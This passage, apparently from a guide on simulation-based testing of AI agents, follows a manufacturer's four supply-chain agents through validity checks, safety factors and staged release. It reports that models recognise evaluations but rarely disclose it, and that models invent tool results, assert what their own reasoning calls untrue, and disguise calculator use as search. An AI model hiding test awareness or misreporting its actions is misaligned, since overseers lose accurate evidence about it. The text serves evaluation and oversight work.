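A team also can't rely on agents to say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

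A group of agents is more likely than a single agent to detect a simulation, partly because more agents have more chances to notice a clue. If each agent independently had a 5% chance of becoming suspicious in a run, at least one of four agents would become suspicious in 19% of runs, and at least one of 40 in 87%. The real increase may be smaller, because agents that share a model are likely to notice the same clues. Agents can also compare what they have seen. Two slightly different replies from the simulated supplier may look normal separately but reveal the simulation when the procurement and planning agents discuss them.

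The suspicion can then spread. If the planning agent writes "these orders look like a test" to its colleagues, the sentence enters their histories, and they may save it in memory for the rest of the run. Agents that would not have noticed anything themselves now act on another agent's guess. No published work seems to measure how often this happens, but false beliefs do spread between agents in this way, as they did among the four agents that spent days looking for an invented contact list.

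The manufacturer can use matched runs to measure how much agents' suspicion of a test affects the result. In half of the runs, the message system adds one sentence to a planning message, suggesting that the company may be running a test. If the agents order, question and approve at the same rates in both halves, their suspicions probably don't affect the result much. If the rates differ, the team should look for the clues that make agents suspicious and remove them. It should also separately analyse the runs in which an agent mentions a test, though agents in other runs may be suspicious without saying so.

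### What money can fix

More money and engineering can improve a simulation when the information it lacks already exists somewhere. The company's inbox shows which kinds of email are missing, a willing supplier can bring its agent to a joint exercise, and engineers can copy the live software more exactly. The errors that Williams and colleagues traced to their simulated setting are another example. They suspect that the separate software caused these errors and have since stopped using it.

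If each agent can be in ten situations, each additional agent multiplies the number of joint situations to simulate by ten. Simulations also have to keep getting more realistic, because OpenAI has found that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

Spending money can't reveal information that doesn't exist yet or that someone is hiding. Nobody can observe how suppliers respond to a release before it happens, and a stranger's agent can conceal its abilities. A company can only limit the damage from such surprises, by capping what its agents may spend and keeping their actions reversible.

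### What a clean result supports

Suppose the manufacturer starts 300 short runs with the wrong forecast, and no oversized order reaches the supplier in any of them. By the earlier calculation, the failure rate in this simulation is probably below about 1%. Applying that figure to the factory assumes that none of the differences between the simulation and the factory raises the rate much. The simulated runs cannot test this assumption, however many there are.

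A clean result is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the simulation was to reveal a problem. Say the engineers initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 20%, and the simulation would reveal such a flaw 70% of the time. After a clean result, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If the flaw depends on a cause that the simulation leaves out, the simulation can never reveal it, and the chance stays at 20%.

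The team can estimate the 70% by collecting past failures from its own records and other companies, then checking how many the simulation can reproduce. Williams and colleagues did something similar and found that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They regard this as limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. Known failures are also probably easier to reproduce than unknown ones, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

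A failure is more informative than a clean run because a single oversized order getting through shows that these agents can make the mistake. The team then only has to ask whether the same conditions could arise in the factory. After 300 clean runs, the manufacturer can report that its four agents, with their current settings and the simulated manager and suppliers, let no oversized order through. It should add that no run included a supplier's own agent or a seller from the open web. It cannot justify promising that the agents will never over-order.

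## Comparing predictions with deployment and deciding on release

The manufacturer now has a simulated failure rate and a list of situations that no run included. Before the four agents spend real money, the company needs to know how wrong such a rate is likely to be. It can find out by recording the rate as a forecast before deployment, then measuring the actual failure rate in deployment.

### Why a believable simulation can still be wrong

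Researchers often settle for much weaker evidence. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used LLM agents to simulate people. In 22 of them, the main evidence was subjective. For example, human raters or another LLM found the behaviour believable, or the researchers thought it resembled a well-known social pattern. Fifteen studies offered no other evidence. In the worst cases, researchers asked an LLM to rate the plausibility of its own output. Most of the studies also relied on a single run.

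Believability is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because language models write believable text either way. Suppose that 95% of accurate simulations look believable, but so do 90% of inaccurate ones. If the manufacturer initially gives its simulation a 50% chance of being accurate, a believable transcript should raise that estimate only to about 51%. Readers are also poor judges of realism. Larooij and Törnberg cite research in which untrained people struggled to tell AI text from human text, although statistical comparisons found clear differences.

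One person classified all the studies in the review, which covers simulations of people. The review's criticism therefore applies mainly to the manufacturer's simulated managers and sales clerks, but Larooij and Törnberg's remedy also works for the four agents. They ask for evidence that concerns the simulation's purpose, comes from outside the simulation and holds over several runs. The manufacturer should compare the size and timing of simulated orders with real ones, and give less weight to whether the emails sound right.

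A simulation can mislead even when its totals match those in deployment. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that a simulation can reproduce how a group behaves over time without reproducing how its members behave. Suppose the simulated manager rejects too many orders and the simulated factory uses too little material. The stock level may look right because the two errors cancel out. If the company then tests a new approval rule, the rule will change the first error but not the second, and the forecast will be wrong.

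### Five kinds of validity

Reid and colleagues recommend judging a test by five kinds of validity, and the finished supply-chain simulation has a weakness under each.

Content validity concerns how much the simulation covers. The manufacturer's runs include a wrong forecast and five other faults, but no supplier's agent. The simulated inbox also lacks some kinds of sender. Reid and colleagues ask whether the scenarios vary what each agent knows, how much time it has and how well it can communicate. The 400 planned runs include lost and contradictory information, but none imposes a deadline.

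A test has construct validity if it measures what the team cares about. Reid and colleagues give the example of measuring coordination by counting messages that express agreement, even though agents can agree on a bad plan. The manufacturer counts oversized orders that reach the supplier. An agent that split 105,000 kits into ten orders of 10,500 would get a perfect score, so the team should also track the total quantity ordered each month.

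Criterion validity requires the results to agree with a trusted standard, such as real outcomes. The agents have no real outcomes yet, but the team can check the environment without the agents by feeding last year's actual orders, sales and deliveries into the simulation and comparing the resulting stock with the warehouse's count. If the simulation ends the year with 5,200 kits and the warehouse had 4,000, the error is in the environment, because no agent took part.

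*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats the gap between simulated and real settings as a separate source of error in agent tests. Comparisons may carry over to real settings better than rates do. *GAUGE* (2026) tested 25 agents with simulated users and then changed the model that played the user. The average success rate changed, but the order of the agents stayed similar. The order of closely matched agents was much less certain, with a rank correlation of 0.51 among the top 11 agents and 0.93 among all 25. The manufacturer can therefore put more trust in a large difference between two approval rules than in either rule's failure rate.

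Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens if people rely on a result that turns out to be wrong. A manager who reads "no oversized orders in 300 runs" might remove the approval step to save time, even though that step was one reason there were no oversized orders. The team can reduce this risk by listing the safeguards that each result depends on.

### How OpenAI's forecasts turned out

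Williams and colleagues provide the best-documented test of such forecasts. As described earlier, an unreleased model writes the next reply in real conversations drawn at random from recent use. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, the researchers use the rate at which an LLM judge finds it as their forecast. After release, the same judge, with the same instructions, examines real conversations.

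The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts as much as from 10 to 100. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation was fairly easy to get, because the most common behaviours are over 100 times as frequent as the rarest. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

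Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. The researchers compared their method with a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in earlier models. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had answered those prompts unsafely, so they could not predict any change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

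Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to very poor. The table gives some of them, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
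| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. But it wrongly predicted that the calculator trick, the source of the 21-fold error mentioned earlier, would become much rarer. The trick became three times as common.

On average, the simulation's forecasts scored no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an improvement). The forecasts came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change works well when rates stay about the same, but nobody knows in advance which rates will.

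The history of these forecasts is a good reason to keep every version. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors that had both favoured the simulation. In the comparison with unchanged rates, the p-value was 0.64 for the first forecasts, 0.20 for the new ones and 0.66 after the corrections.

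### Where the error came from

Williams and colleagues used the rerun of GPT-5.4 described earlier to separate errors caused by the simulated setting from those caused by changes in what users write. Let F be the original forecast, R the rate in this rerun and D the real rate. Then

F / D = (F / R) × (R / D)

F/R measures the effect of using different conversations, since F and R come from the same model in the same simulated setting. R/D measures the effect of the setting, because the model and the kind of conversations stay the same. If F is 30, R is 20 and D is 40, the older conversations raised the forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the simulated setting halved it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 25% too low.

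Changes in the conversations contributed less to GPT-5.4's largest errors than the setting did, but their effect was not negligible. Rates often varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, though old public data still has some value. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.

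The manufacturer can divide its own error in the same way after a pilot. It reruns the simulation with the sales reports, outside emails and delivery delays from the pilot, then compares the three rates. The division is less exact with several agents because they write many of one another's inputs, and if they place a different order in the rerun, nobody knows how the real supplier would have responded.

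All these results come from one model writing one reply at a time, so they don't cover errors that spread between agents. The manufacturer can copy the procedure by choosing its measurements in advance, recording its forecasts and checking them after release, but it has no reason to expect a typical error as small as a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison was made within a simulation, so it is not yet evidence that the forecast rates are accurate.

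### Choosing a safety factor

The company multiplies the simulated failure rate by the safety factor n, introduced earlier, to allow for such errors. Reid and colleagues leave the exact size of n to the user.

A record of past forecasts is the best guide to n. Doubling each of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have matched or exceeded the real rate for 15 behaviours. Multiplying by 4 would have been enough for 19, and the remaining behaviour, the calculator trick, would have needed a factor of 21. A company with 20 forecasts of its own could do the same calculation and decide how many underestimates it can accept.

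A company without such a record has to estimate the effect of each known difference between the simulation and the real system. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts these differences into four groups: what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds, and how the test measures success. An invented estimate for the manufacturer follows.

| Group | Difference from the real system | Evidence | Factor |
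|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The simulated manager has fewer other emails to read | Real managers missed 1.5 times as many planted errors with a full inbox | 1.5 |
| Action | The real purchasing software lets agents copy old orders | Failures rose by a fifth in a trial with this function | 1.2 |
| Response | The simulated supplier questions large orders too often | Failures doubled with a supplier that accepted everything | 2 |
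| Measurement | The count misses split orders | A manual check found 1.4 times as many failures | 1.4 |

The product is 5.04, so the team uses n = 5. Multiplying the factors assumes that each has the same effect regardless of the others. The team can test this by making two of the changes together and checking whether failures rise by the product of their factors.

Suppose the company adopts the two changes that did well in the replays. The forecasting agent notes when a chart is hard to read, and the manager sees last year's order beside each request. In 300 new runs with the wrong forecast, three oversized orders reach the supplier. The observed rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. The team starts from the upper bound because n allows for differences between the simulation and the factory, not for the uncertainty from having only 300 runs. Multiplying by 5 gives 13%.

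With 200 charts a year and one tenfold misreading per 500 charts, as before, there are 0.4 such misreadings a year. At a failure rate of 13%, they lead to 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.052 oversized orders a year, or about one every 19 years. Each oversized order loses $2.52 million, so the average annual cost is about $131,000. Using the observed failure rate of 1%, without a safety factor, would have given about $10,000.

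If the company has set a limit of $50,000 a year, the system fails. The team could try to lower the failure rate further, but limiting the damage may be easier. If a monthly cap on purchases reduces the cost of one wrong forecast to $500,000, the annual figure falls to $26,000.

A safety factor still cannot help with a failure that the simulation never produced. Applying the factor to the upper bound avoids multiplying an observed rate of zero. After 300 runs without the failure, the bound is 1%, and a factor of 5 raises it to 5%. But this figure depends only on the number of runs and the chosen factor, so it would be the same for every failure that did not occur, from an order placed with a fraudster to a failure that the software makes impossible. If the simulation leaves out the cause of a failure, the real rate could be far above 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly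 warns that finding no failures in the model's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Four stages with stopping rules

Reid and colleagues divide testing into simulation, a sandbox, a limited pilot and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage exposes the company to more harm than the one before, and a result that contradicts an earlier stage is a reason to investigate before going further. OpenAI describes a similar order for its own models, from isolated research environments to closely monitored internal use and then to outside users.

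The team should decide in advance what would stop each stage, because people can easily excuse a bad result after months of work and with a launch date approaching. The manufacturer's rules could look like this.

| Stage | What is new | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The four agents work together | An expected loss above $50,000 a year, after the safety factor |
| Sandbox | Copies of the company's software and permissions | Seven oversized orders in 100 runs with the wrong forecast, or any contact with an outside system |
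| Pilot | Real customers, suppliers and managers, for one product line over 63 working days | Three of ten forecasts outside their ranges, or $20,000 of unnecessary purchases |
| Monitored release | All product lines, with normal supervision | Seven oversized requests to managers in a month, or one oversized order at a supplier |

The sandbox limit of seven failures in 100 runs is based on the simulation. If the true failure rate were 2.6%, seven or more failures would occur less than 2% of the time, so reaching the limit would be good evidence that the sandbox contains a problem that the simulation did not.

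A pilot is too small to measure how often the 105K error occurs. If the product line has 12 charts in the quarter, the company should expect 0.024 tenfold misreadings, so a pilot with no misreadings is almost no evidence that the error is rare. The team can run a drill by planting a wrong forecast and setting the software to hold any resulting order before it leaves the company.

The pilot is a much better test of the assumptions behind the simulation. Before it starts, the team writes down ten forecasts, each with a range that should contain the real value 90% of the time. For example, the team might predict that suppliers will take 4 to 9 hours to answer, that managers will question 5% to 12% of requests, and that the agents will send 15 to 25 requests a day. If the ranges are right and the ten results are independent, three or more results will fall outside their ranges only 7% of the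 time.

The team should also compare its forecasts with a simple alternative, as OpenAI did. It has no earlier agents to compare with, but it can use last year's figures for the human staff. If those figures predict the pilot's results better than the simulation does, the simulation has added little. The manufacturer can also judge each forecast by its worst month, because a good average can hide a month in which the forecast was poor. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they compared their stadium simulation with videos from two years and scored it by the year in which it did worse.

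### What close supervision hides

The pilot's extra supervision can hide coordination problems. Suppose ten faulty requests reach the pilot's manager, who has five minutes for each and stops all ten. The company loses nothing, and the pilot looks like a success. With one minute for each request, the same manager might stop only seven. The stopping rules for later stages should therefore depend on how many faulty requests reach a manager, as well as how many get through.

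Staff who step in without being asked can hide problems with the agents. If a logistics clerk notices a late truck and tells the production planning agent, the pilot won't show that the logistics agent failed to pass on the news. The company should record every time someone steps in. Engineers can then recreate the situation in the sandbox without the help and see what the agents do.

The team should reduce supervision to its normal level before giving the agents more product lines. If both change in the same week and errors rise, the team will not know which change caused the rise.

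After release, the company keeps counting the same way and compares the counts with its forecasts. Suppose it expects an average of two oversized requests a month. Stopping when there are six in a month would cause at least one false alarm in 18% of years, compared with 5% if it stops at seven. But with the higher limit, the company would usually take longer to detect a real problem. If the true average is six a month, it has a 91% chance of detecting the problem within three months with a limit of six, and a 78% chance with a limit of seven. The company chooses seven because it also stops as soon as one oversized order reaches a supplier.

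### The release record

The company can record its decision on one page so that anyone who later changes the system can see what the decision depended on. The entries below are illustrative.

| Entry | Supply-chain system |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to all product lines, with monitoring |
| System | Four agents, one dated model version, prompts version 15, full manifest attached |
| Main risk | A forecast ten times too high leads to an oversized order |
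| Simulation | 3 failures in 300 runs with the wrong forecast; upper bound 2.6% |
| Sandbox | 2 failures in 100 runs; no contact with outside systems |
| Pilot | 9 of 10 forecasts within range; suppliers answered more slowly than predicted |
| Human help in the pilot | Managers stopped 10 of 10 faulty requests; about 3 would probably pass at a normal workload |
| Safety factor | 5, from four estimated differences; no earlier forecasts to check it against |
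| Expected loss | $26,000 a year with the purchase cap; the limit is $50,000 |
| Required safeguards | Monthly purchase cap, manager's approval, last year's order shown beside each request |
| Not tested | Suppliers' own agents, sellers from the open web, urgent deadlines, more than 16 agents |
| Stop and return to manual ordering | Seven oversized requests in a month, or one oversized order at a supplier |
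| Test again before | A new model or prompt, a new agent or tool, a change to the approval rules, or a supplier's switch to an agent |
| Responsible | Head of operations, who can stop the agents without further approval |
| Next review | After three months, comparing every forecast with the real figure |
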